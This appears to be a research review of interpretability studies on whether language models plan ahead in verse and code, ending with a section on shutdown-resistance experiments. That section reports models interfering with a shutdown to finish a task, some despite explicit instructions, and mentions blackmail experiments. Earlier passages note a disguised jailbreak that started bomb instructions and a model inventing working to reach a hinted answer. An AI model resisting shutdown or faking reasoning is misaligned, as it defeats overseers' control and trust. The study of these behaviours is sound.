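The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is weaker evidence of planning than the change from "like a starving" to "a powerful". A model could list a few rhymes for "grab it" at the line break and not use the list until the last word. Removing "rabbit" from the list would then change the ending to "habit". Such a model would do forward planning, because it prepares its rhymes early, but not backward planning, because it never writes towards one of them.

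In a model that improvises, ruling out "rabbit" wouldn't change the earlier words in the line. The model would write that his hunger was like a starving habit, which makes little sense. Haiku instead changed the grammar three words before the end so that the new ending fitted.

Lindsey and colleagues also drew a graph for the word "like". In it, the "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features that are active before comparisons, such as phrases starting "like a". A line about hunger needs a comparison to end in "rabbit" but not to end in "habit", because hunger can be a habit.

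Maar and colleagues use a test to measure this kind of preparation across many poems. They take a second line that a model has written, remove the first line and the last word, and ask the model to supply the missing word. For example, the model should complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" more often than chance if it wrote the line to lead to that rhyme. Lines from all the models they tested showed this effect to some degree.

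The injected words usually came at the end of the line, which suggests that the model was aiming at a particular last word. A defender of the momentum view could argue that "rabbit" was only a topic, and that an active idea of an animal makes comparisons with animals more likely. But those comparisons could then appear anywhere in the line. In one poem about boxes of books, injecting "rabbit" produced a line about stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit", in which the verbs prepare for the final word.

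Claude also showed a sign of backward planning when the researchers gave it a hard calculation, the cosine of a large number, with a hint about the answer. It sometimes worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value that would lead to the hinted answer. Here the target was already in the prompt, whereas in the poem the model had to come up with "rabbit" itself.

The same model can also behave much as the momentum view predicts. In another experiment, a disguised request tricked Haiku into starting to give bomb-making instructions. Anthropic found that features for correct grammar and consistency then pushed it to continue, even though it had detected that it should refuse. It refused only after finishing the sentence.

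### How far the Haiku result reaches

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are among the successes. They call these examples existence proofs that a mechanism operates in some cases, and make no claim about how often it does.

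The graphs have other limits. In a joint review, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several organisations point out that each graph explains one prompt and doesn't reveal a general method. The features also miss some of the model's activity, and in many cases they miss so much that researchers can't trace the important steps.

Maar and colleagues object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, which outsiders can't check. *Planning or Improvisation?* adds that the original paper doesn't report the steering strength for the test that moved the intervention along the prompt. This matters because the best strength varied 25-fold across the small open models in the later paper's tests. In one model, replacing one injected feature with another raised the effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to nearly 34,000 times.

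Attempts to find the same mechanism in open models have mostly failed. Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in several large models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on those activations to produce the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found little planning in couplets by Qwen-3 models.

These problems leave it unclear how often Haiku plans and how many other models do. They cast less doubt on the carrot poem. A sceptic would have to explain why changing features at the line break produced a fluent line with different grammar and an ending that matched the change.

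### The same couplet in a smaller model

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. Their checklist for planning comes down to two criteria. If $y_n$ is the next token and $y_m$ a later one, a feature counts as a plan for $y_m$ when it meets both:

- **Future-token encoding:** when the researchers convert the feature's direction $d$ directly into scores for the vocabulary, $y_m$ is among the highest-scoring tokens.
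- **Precursor influence:** replacing the activations $h$ at an earlier position with $h-\alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, changes $y_n$ and at least one token on the way to $y_m$, and removes $y_m$.

The result can depend on which token the researchers test. Haiku's "rabbit" and "habit" lines both begin "His hunger was", so suppressing the "rabbit" feature would not change the first word, and the feature would fail the second criterion there. It would pass at the fourth word, where "like" became "a". A fair test therefore has to examine every token in the line.

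That requires a lot of computation. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and the researchers' tool finds about 16,000 features in each. Over 100 tokens, this gives about 42 million combinations of layer, feature and position (the paper's 4.2 million seems to be a slip). The researchers narrowed the search as follows:

1. For a given next token, they found the smallest set of features that recovered at least 60 per cent of the model's original prediction with all the others set to zero. This left 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
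2. They kept the features that pointed to a token the model would write later, and grouped those with the same layer, position and target.
3. They subtracted each group at several strengths and checked for the three changes.
4. For groups that passed, they worked backwards to find the earliest position where the subtraction still removed the later token.
5. For the rest, they subtracted the features just before the later token, to look for the purely late effect that marks improvisation.

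Gemma completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers tested every word of that line and found no feature that met both criteria. They then looked through the roughly 26,000 features behind the choice of "habit". Some responded to sounds such as "et" and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab" or "must". The features pointing to "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

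The line reads like improvisation, because "crunchy" suits a carrot but doesn't prepare for "habit". But one poem is weak evidence. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so a single poem might well show no sign of planning even if the model planned exactly as Haiku does.

*Planning or Improvisation?* provides more evidence from the base version of the same model. It used pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each poem. Before the model wrote the fourth line, the researchers replaced all its activations at the line break with those from the other poem. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

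When the experiment instead injected "around" at the line break, 703 of 720 lines began with it. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymed with the original poem. Haiku usually produced an injected word at the end of the line, while Gemma produced it immediately. The two studies identified their features differently, which could explain part of this contrast, but the activation swap didn't depend on features.

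The question isn't settled for small models in general, since Maar and colleagues report signs of planned rhymes in models with as few as one billion parameters.

### Sixty small programs

Nainani and colleagues next studied programming, where a later token often determines what must come before it. They took 60 tasks from Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a collection of short Python tasks, each with tests that the finished program must pass. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which was further trained to follow requests, could already solve all 60.

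One task was to sort a list of school subjects and marks, such as English 88 and Maths 97, by mark. The model had written `return sorted(marks` and needed either a comma or a closing bracket. It wrote the comma and continued:

`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

Python counts from zero, so the `1` makes it sort by the second item in each pair. A feature active at the word "sorted" already pointed to "1", which the model would write eight tokens after the comma. When the researchers subtracted that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. The resulting program, `return sorted(marks)`, sorts the subjects alphabetically and fails the tests. The researchers conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was going to write "1".

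In another task, the model had to calculate tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The formula is

$$T(n)=\frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6},$$

so a pyramid five layers high contains 35 balls. As the model was about to write the formula's first bracket, a feature already pointed to the "2" in $n+2$. Without that feature, the model abandoned the formula and wrote a program that adds one to the previous answer, which gives 5 instead of 35.

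The researchers classified 13 of the 60 tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation. They found no clear rule for when the model used each method, and the model could switch between them from one token to the next within a task.

### Plans that may not be plans

In the pyramid example, the researchers trace the supposed plan for "2" back to the word "find" in the instruction to "find the nth tetrahedral number". A transformer's activations at any position depend only on the text up to that position, and at "find" the model hadn't yet read which number it had to calculate. The feature there met both criteria, but it can't have been a plan for this formula. It may make digits or calculations more likely in general, or subtracting it may have disturbed everything that came later.

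The sorting example is more convincing, but it has a similar weakness. The earliest feature was in the first layer at "sorted", where the model can have done little to combine that word with the rest of the task. Programmers often sort by the second item, so the feature may reflect a common association between "sorted" and "1". Such an association could still lead the model to write the comma, even if the model hadn't worked out what this task needed.

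A useful check would be to subtract random features at the same strength and count how often the same three changes occur. If they occurred often, the criteria would indicate damage more than plans. *Planning or Improvisation?* used similar controls for its own steering. None of its 60 random features and directions gave the target word a probability above 0.007 per cent, while the chosen features gave it 48 and 85 per cent in the two models where steering worked well.

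The researchers could not classify the other 36 tasks. One unclear case was "for" in a task about divisible numbers, where the prompt already contained the word. In other cases, steering disrupted much more than a plan. Subtracting a feature for the minus sign produced a meaningless line of code followed by a long column of quotation marks, and subtracting one for an opening bracket produced a stream of "the".

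With so many tasks unclassified, the 13 to 11 split is a poor estimate of how often Gemma plans. It may have planned in anywhere from 22 per cent of tasks, if none of the unclassified ones involved planning, to 82 per cent, if all of them did. The rule about prompts may also exclude many real plans, because programs often reuse names and symbols from the task description.

### What instruction tuning adds

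Nainani and colleagues also gave the 24 classified tasks to the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which had no instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. The instruction-tuned version solved all 24 because the researchers had chosen tasks it could solve.

If the base model's six failures had been spread at random over the 24 tasks, all six would have fallen in the planning group only about 1 per cent of the time. So the difference is probably real, but the planning tasks may have been harder. In addition, the labels describe how the instruction-tuned model solved each task, and the base model may have worked differently.

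The researchers found that the base model often planned too, but badly. When asked to arrange digits into the largest possible number, the instruction-tuned model planned the word "sort" in `digits.sort()`, though only two tokens ahead. The base model planned "max" instead and never sorted the digits. When the researchers suppressed "sort" in the instruction-tuned model, it failed in the same way. They conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of plan but does not create the ability to plan.

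The base model's attempt at the pyramid task gives the best support for this. Its features pointed both to "2", which belongs in the correct formula, and to a minus sign, much as Haiku's pointed to both "rabbit" and "habit". It followed the minus sign and wrote $1+2(n-1)$, which gives 9 for a pyramid of five layers. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula. Random damage would rarely repair a broken program like this, though it could easily break a working one.

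## Whether internal planning grows with model size

Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared for the end of its line of verse, but Gemma-2-2B apparently did not. Size could explain the difference, since Haiku is probably much larger, though Anthropic has not published the figure. But the two models come from different companies and also differ in many other ways. To isolate the effect of size, researchers test families of open models, in which one developer trains several sizes by similar methods.

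Three studies from 2026 looked for planning in models of different sizes, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In January, Maar and colleagues called planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as one billion parameters. In April, Hanna and Ameisen found that only models with at least 14 billion parameters planned consistently, and even those rarely planned more than a word or two ahead. In May, Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on rhyme information stored at the line break.

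The measurements behind these conclusions mostly agree. The studies differ in what they count as a plan and in where they looked for it:

| Study | Models | What counts as planning | Where they intervened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | An early change alters a later word, and the words in between lead up to it | Last word of the first line, the line break, or the end of a question | Present in every model, stronger in larger ones |
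| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | A representation of a later word causes both that word and a context that suits it | Just before "a" or "an", and at the end of a first line | Consistent for "a" and "an" at 14B, but little backward planning in couplets |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Swapping the activations at one position redirects the rhyme | Mainly the last word of the first line and the line break | The line break controls the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B |

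### Steering a rhyme in 23 models

Maar and colleagues used ten rhyme sounds, with 105 opening lines for each. They calculated steering directions from average activations, as they did for the questions about "eye" and "heart". They then added these directions at a single token of a new first line. For each model and pair of rhymes, they used the layer and position where steering worked best.

Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

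The new line diverges from the original after its second word, which looks like backward planning. Maar and colleagues checked this with their regeneration test, in which a model supplies the last word without seeing the first line. For every model, ordinary lines led to the original rhyme more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other rhymes turned up. Steered lines led to their new rhyme about as often.

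Beating chance is weak evidence of planning. A model would pass if unrelated lines ended in a word like "night" 3 per cent of the time and lines written for that rhyme did so 10 per cent of the time, even though nine in ten of the lines written for the rhyme gave no useful hint of it. Words that rhyme also tend to share subjects, as "night", "light" and "bright" do, so a line about the moon might lead to "light" whether or not the model was aiming for a rhyme. The steered lines are better evidence because the first line kept its original subject, but an average over lines ending in "night" and "light" could still reflect some of their subject as well as their sound.

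### What steering the last word changes

In most of the 23 models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. The position matters because steering at the last word may only change which word the model has to rhyme with.

A model could rhyme with an altered first line without planning ahead. Just before writing the last word of the couplet, it could look back at the first line, find the altered sound and rhyme with it. Similarly, a poet who hears a line end in "night" instead of "wing" can finish the couplet with "light" even if she chooses her rhyme at the last moment.

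Steering at the last word is weak evidence of forward planning. Maar and colleagues argue that changing an early position could predictably change a later word only if the early position represented the plan. By that reasoning, a word in the prompt would also represent a plan whenever editing it predictably changed a later word. The main evidence for planning in their paper is therefore how the middle of the line changes.

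This objection applies less to the results on questions. When the researchers steered a model from "eye" towards "heart", the article tended to change too, and this happened in all 23 models. Steering may only have changed what the question seemed to ask, but the model still had to choose the article before it wrote the noun. Gemma-3-27B gave a similar result for a question about seven keys, four of them lost. The correct answer is "are 3", but steering made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of its answers and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers instead wrote "is" into the prompt, the model never continued with "1", so steering must have changed the number as well as the verb. This was one of the best cases, though. Across the test questions, steering changed the number in at most 9 per cent of answers.

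The most direct way to answer the objection is to keep the required rhyme fixed and change only the planned word. Maar and colleagues did this with a line ending in "tight", steering the model at the line break towards either "night" or "light". Both words rhyme with "tight", so any effect had to come from something more specific than the sound. Steering changed a word's probability by at most 20 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and 50 per cent in Gemma-3-27B. Of the results in their study, this is the most similar to the switch between "rabbit" and "habit" in Haiku. They suggest that planning for a particular word may emerge only in larger models, but they report the result for only one test line and two models from different generations.

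### When a model knows the answer too late

Hanna and Ameisen set a harder test, since the model had to choose the right article without help. They wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, including one that calls for "an accountant". Every Qwen-3 model did well when the correct article was "a". When it was "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters still wrote "a" every time, the 4-billion and 8-billion models sometimes wrote "an", and the 14-billion model did so in more than 80 per cent of cases.

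The small models' errors probably don't all come from not knowing the nouns, since they also chose the wrong verb in a counting task whose answer they could work out. Given a story in which there were five dogs and four left, they wrote "there are 1 dog". The number was correct but had no influence on the verb before it. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the correct number.

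As models get larger, the features for the planned word seem to become active more dependably. In cases that needed "an", the two smallest models had few such features. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models had many when they succeeded and far fewer when they failed. The largest model had many whether it succeeded or failed. Boosting these features helped the middle-sized models, while boosting randomly chosen ones didn't, so the rest of the mechanism was probably already in place.

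This is compatible with the shifts that Maar and colleagues found in one-billion-parameter models. A steered model can write "an" somewhat more often and still usually choose the wrong article. Maar and colleagues' test was also easier, because they chose common nouns that small models could guess and put two worked examples in the prompt, one with "a bicycle" and one with "an airplane". Hanna and Ameisen gave one example, chosen at random, and most of their nouns took "a".

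The results also differed between languages. In Spanish, where the choice between "el" and "la" depends on the noun's gender, Qwen-3 had few planning features, and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, similar to "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping planning features between ten Chinese sentences produced the other sentence's measure word about 20 per cent of the time in the smallest model and 52 per cent in the largest.

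Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with tasks that are common in their training and where planning most reduces their prediction errors. If that is right, whether a model plans depends on the task. A model can plan for "an accountant" and fail to plan for "la", so a good score on articles is weak evidence that it plans in a different task.

### Two tests that disagree about the same couplets

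Hanna and Ameisen tested couplets with 985 first lines on 43 topics. Qwen-3 14B produced a correct rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. They then suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The model switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, although the objection about steering the last word applies here too.

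The test for backward planning used two lines, the one the model wrote under steering and the one it had written originally, each with its last word removed. The model, still steered towards the new rhyme, completed both. If the steered line had led up to the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily when completing that line. It did about equally well with either line.

Both research groups tested Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the choice of model can't fully explain why one found backward planning and the other found little. The groups also tested for different things. Maar and colleagues hide the first line, so only the second line can suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen keep the rhyme available to the model and test whether the new line makes the rhyme easier to use.

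The bird couplet shows how a line could pass one test and fail the other. "Soaring above bathed in a golden" suggests "light" even to someone who hasn't seen the first line, so it passes the regeneration test. But a competent poet who needs a rhyme for "night" can do without that hint and finish the original line as "Soaring above where true joy will ignite". Hanna and Ameisen's result therefore shows that preparation adds little for a model that already has the rhyme, though the model may still prepare a little.

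The researchers also traced the mechanism, and their results suggest that Qwen-3 usually handles the rhyme late. Near the end of the second line, certain features activate and direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it retrieves the sound. When the researchers boosted these features near the start of the second line, the models rhymed too early and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

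The rhyme has some influence before the last word. In the 8-billion and 14-billion models, steering changed the middle of the line more than resampling did. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active while the model wrote "in the". Boosting such features in children's stories produced phrases like "in the night" and "had a recurring dream". But only about 10 per cent of the 14-billion model's outputs made sense and contained the chosen word, with the preceding words adapted to fit it.

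Gemma-2-9B shows a similar pattern. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the text, and Maar and colleagues identified two that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. Copying only these heads' activations from a steered run reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect in four examples. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect word choice only near its end. In both models, the rhyme seems to shape a closing phrase more than a whole line.

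### Why the line break is a poor test of planning

Ma and Rui first tested how well a probe could predict the coming rhyme. In ordinary text, a probe predicting the eighth token ahead did no better than guessing from token frequencies alone. In couplets, a probe at the line break did far better at predicting the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens later.

They then compared probes at the line break with probes at the first word after it. In Gemma-3, the line break's largest advantage rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen and Llama families, the line break had a clear advantage only in the largest models. By this measure, planning appears to grow with size in all three families.

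Activation patching gave a different answer. The researchers took pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear", and replaced activations from one with those from the other. These are the shares of second lines that took the other rhyme when they replaced every layer at one position:

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
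| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3-27B, replacing one layer at the line break redirected 63 per cent of lines, though the uncertainty is wide (48 to 78 per cent) because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Replacing the last word worked in early layers but stopped working around layer 30, where replacing the line break began to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads. Changing only what those heads carried from the rhyming word to the line break redirected 57 per cent of lines, nine tenths of the full effect, while changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

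The experiment doesn't rule out planning in the other 13 models. By a late layer, the activations at "fright" may include a list of words that would fit, such as "night" and "light", which the model could use at later tokens. Replacing the last word was effective in late layers as well as early ones in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which is consistent with this. It is equally possible that the model retrieves only the sound from "fright" and picks the rhyming word when it has to produce one.

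A model might also form its plan after it starts the second line. Ma and Rui replaced single positions in that line and found no effect on the rhyme. This is evidence against a plan held at any one of those positions, though replacing one position might not disrupt a plan spread across several.

Relying on the line break doesn't prove planning either. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B may only copy the sound from one position to the next, and reading a copy requires no more foresight than reading the original. Ma and Rui scored the final rhyme but didn't test whether the earlier words prepared for it, and their prompts fixed the first few words of the second line. Maar and colleagues provide better evidence that this model plans. When they steered it toward a new rhyme, the earlier words in the line led up to that rhyme. When they blocked its attention to just the last word or just the line break,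 it could still use the other, and it failed only when they blocked both.

Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break. Gemma-3-27B uses it, but Llama-3.1-70B, with more than twice as many parameters, doesn't. Steering at the line break had a strong effect in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, but none in the larger Gemma-3-12B. Maar and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma-2-9B for words that rhyme with "night", which becomes active at the line break after such a word. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B doesn't become active there. Something in the design or training of these models must matter, but neither study identifies what.

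### Preparing for later tokens without planning them

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations for why activations contain information about later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something now because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the next token. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the results also happen to be useful for later tokens.

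Ordinary training can reward pre-caching. If $\ell_j$ is the prediction error at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the network's weights as used at position $i$, the gradient that adjusts the weights is

$$\nabla\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve the prediction at position $i$, while those with $j>i$ adjust the computation there to help with later predictions. An error in predicting the twelfth token can therefore change what the network learns to compute at the fifth. People who say that training optimizes the computation at each position only for predicting the next token overlook these terms.

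Wu and colleagues trained models without the terms with $j>i$, which they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the models performed. They first used an artificial task in which a small network sometimes had to apply a complicated function to each of the last ten numbers and add up the results. The easy method is to calculate the function for each number as it arrives and do the addition later. With ordinary training, the network learned this method and reached an error of 0.003 on one version of the task. With myopic training, the error was 1.03, not far below the 1.26 that a network would get by always answering zero.

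The difference was much smaller on ordinary language. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with ordinary training was about as uncertain of the next token as someone choosing among 27 equally likely options. Myopic training raised this to 30, and for a version that couldn't use earlier activations at all, the figure was 206. So most of the benefit of earlier computation came from breadcrumbs. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. But the researchers started those experiments from models that had already been trained the ordinary way, so some of the gap may come from the difficulty of undoing what a model has learned.

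Pre-caching is a weaker notion than planning. A network that stores part of a sum has prepared for a later token without choosing it, and need not have adjusted any earlier token to suit it. Larger models may do more pre-caching and still choose each rhyme only when they reach it. That would also explain how rhyme information at the line break can become easier to decode as models grow, in models that hardly use it there.

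### The task matters as much as the model

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) kept the model's design fixed and varied the task in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They trained small transformers from scratch, some on sentences from an artificial grammar and others to find a path through a network of numbered points. They compressed each model's activations into short codes, then measured how much information the code for the prompt contained about the model's state when it produced each later token.

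On the grammar, the prompt's activations contained the most information about the next token, and by the tenth token after that the amount had fallen to about a fifth. It fell just as rapidly in a model with 0.3 billion parameters. On short paths, with two points missing between the start and the goal, the activations contained more information about the second point than the first. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, which is also the easy way to solve the path-star puzzle.

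On the same prompts, the model's activations also carried information about correct paths that it didn't take. Each puzzle had two correct paths and a false one, which shared no points. On short paths, the activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the false one. On longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45.

These results don't show that the models compared the paths before choosing. Sion points out that a model's activations may reveal valid alternatives because they represent how the points connect, even if the model hasn't worked out where each choice leads. The researchers also didn't change any activations to test whether the model used this information.

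The accuracy figures are another reason for caution about the longer paths. A model with ordinary training solved 92 per cent of the short puzzles but only 60 per cent of the long ones. If all three paths leave from the start, as they seem to in the paper's example, a model that picked one at random and followed it would succeed two times in three. The trained model clearly beat that rate on short paths, so ordinary next-token training can produce some lookahead when the task requires it, but on long paths it did no better than guessing the first step.

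### Training and the gap to current agents

Training after the initial stage also affects planning, though not always in the same direction. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on planning than their base versions. But the tuned models also rhymed better, and all the planning measures rose with rhyming ability, so part of the apparent gain in planning may be a gain in rhyming skill. The same caution applies to their comparison of large and small models.

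Hanna and Ameisen found that tuned models were much better than base models at choosing "is" before "1", but wrote "an" correctly slightly less often. They suggest that this is because choosing an article resembles the text used in initial training, while developers emphasise arithmetic in later training.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that training a model to predict several tokens at once raised its accuracy on long paths from 60 to 85 per cent but made no consistent difference to their measures of planning. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) reports better results on tasks that need longer-range planning when models learn to predict their own later activations at several distances. Better performance could come from longer internal plans or from better use of the text.

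These experiments differ considerably from an agent managing a server. The largest model in the three 2026 studies has 70 billion parameters, and the target was usually a single word less than a line away. Hanna and Ameisen also switched off Qwen-3's written reasoning, which an agent would normally use. They suggest that reinforcement learning puts more pressure on models to plan, but this remains a hypothesis because comparing base and tuned models doesn't separate its effects from those of other training.

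Some evidence comes from a larger commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, which also ran the PocketOS agent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into ordinary English. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the translations show Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit" before it reaches that word. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that such translations can contain false statements and vary with the layer examined, so they need independent checks.

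The Opus result makes it less likely that the Haiku couplet result was peculiar to one model. It provides little evidence of how far ahead a frontier model plans, because the target was again the last word of a line. The puzzle results suggest that this distance grows slowly, since GPT-5.4 could look only seven steps ahead without writing them down. If models acquire planning task by task, longer plans in verse wouldn't imply longer plans when an agent issues commands. Researchers could test the effect of reinforcement learning more directly by saving copies of one model throughout that training and measuring how early a change to each copy's activations can redirect a later command.

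## Agents that keep going when told to stop, and agents that stop too early

The experiments on couplets tested whether models plan a few words ahead. Researchers can study what keeps an agent working through a whole job by interrupting the job and seeing whether the agent stops.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, did this with thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. The models solved simple maths problems and requested each new one with a command. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would shut it down. A model that complied would make the request anyway. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to solve more problems.

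*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises how often three of the most capable models resisted shutdown. Without an instruction to allow it, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the user's message included that instruction, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that this applied even if the shutdown interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only with an instruction that allowing shutdown should "take priority over literally any other instruction".

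Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of the context) than when it was in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, since developers generally intend the system prompt to take priority over the user's messages. In the worst case, a model interfered 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

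A short quiz puts little text between the system prompt and the action, so a defender of momentum can't easily attribute the system prompt's weaker influence to distance. Models also don't seem to follow a simple rule of favoring later text, since in the investment-fund experiments GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed their opening instructions over a contradictory message from the user.

### Was the instruction clear?

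A model in this quiz has two orders that conflict, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models resisted because they didn't know which order came first. Its researchers built a similar quiz, in which the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so complying with the shutdown meant failing the task. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

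| Version of the quiz | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown outranks the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| No clarification, but the shutdown comes after it submits its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each. A thousand runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The researchers accept that the models might resist again with more runs or a different quiz.

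They used a stricter standard than Schlatter and colleagues, counting anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, including an attempt to submit the answers early or save them. The 7 per cent therefore doesn't mean Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent.

Gemini's written reasoning gives some idea of why it failed to comply. In the version with an advance instruction, the reasoning in every failure included a statement that the model had to complete its task, or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89 per cent of these failures, it also included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game early may assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle.

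Gemini's stated reasoning is weaker evidence than the effect of the wording, because the change from 84 to 100 per cent doesn't depend on believing anything the model wrote. In the blackmail experiments, removing a model's statements about its motives hardly changed what it did, and the same could be true of Gemini's remarks about its task.

Schlatter and colleagues also tried clearer instructions in follow-up work, published while Google DeepMind was preparing its post, but some resistance remained. Google DeepMind then tested their wording in its own quiz and confirmed that it worked less well than the new wording. Part of the difference may come from the new wording's explanation of how to comply. Gemini sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing, which the strict standard counted as a failure, so the new wording corrected a misunderstanding as well as setting a priority.

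Google DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, so its result doesn't cover that model. Grok 4 was instructed to allow shutdown even if that interrupted the task, and it still resisted two times in three. That instruction is hard to call unclear. A commenter on the post made a similar point about the milder wording, arguing that someone told to hand over the pen if asked during a maths quiz would hardly hide it.

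### What four explanations predict

Momentum, unclear instructions, a trained habit of finishing tasks and self-preservation could each make a model resist. They lead to different expectations for the quiz:

| Explanation | Shutdown clearly outranks the task | Shutdown comes after the task | Model learns it will be wiped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum towards the current task | Less resistance, but more again after a long run of problems | Little resistance | No change |
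| Unclear instruction | No resistance | No resistance | No change if the priority is clear |
| Habit of finishing graded tasks | Less resistance, if obeying seems to be part of the task | No resistance | No change |
| Self-preservation | Some resistance remains | Resistance | More resistance |

Of the possible explanations, self-preservation fits the evidence worst. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all accepted a shutdown after submitting their answers, and the prospect of being wiped made no difference when the priority was clear. The models might still have a mild preference for staying on, which instructions easily override. Google DeepMind acknowledges this possibility but says its quiz is too sensitive to wording to measure such a preference.

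The results don't separate the other three as clearly. The quiz is a poor test of momentum because it gives the model so little history. In Google DeepMind's version, the notice arrived with the third problem, and Gemini already failed to comply in 93 per cent of runs. A record of two solved problems seems too short to have that much effect, so the stated task probably explains most of the resistance. Researchers could check by announcing the shutdown after 3, 30 or 300 problems. If resistance rose steadily with the number of problems while the instructions and the remaining work stayed the same, the accumulated record would be having its own effect.

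Most of these models date from 2025 and have successors, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. Thorstad adds that the experiments covered a single task that put nobody at risk of significant harm, and that most of the thirteen models showed little sign of a general problem.

### Protecting the task or protecting itself

Researchers who worry about advanced AI have long expected agents to resist shutdown, because an agent can't achieve its goal if it is turned off. They call staying on a *convergent instrumental goal*, a step that is useful for many different ends. In the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, a DeepMind researcher says a model may resist for either of two reasons. Shutdown would prevent it from finishing its current task, or training has given it a general tendency to preserve itself. The researcher thinks the first reason, together with ordinary instruction-following,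 explains everything in the quiz.

A commenter replied that the first is already the worrying kind. On this view, each new copy of a model could work out afresh that staying on helps with its task, so the copies would all behave in much the same way without needing a lasting wish to survive. A firm instruction stops the behaviour, but this shows only that the model gives the instruction more weight than this reasoning. Someone would also have to foresee each unwanted shortcut to forbid it.

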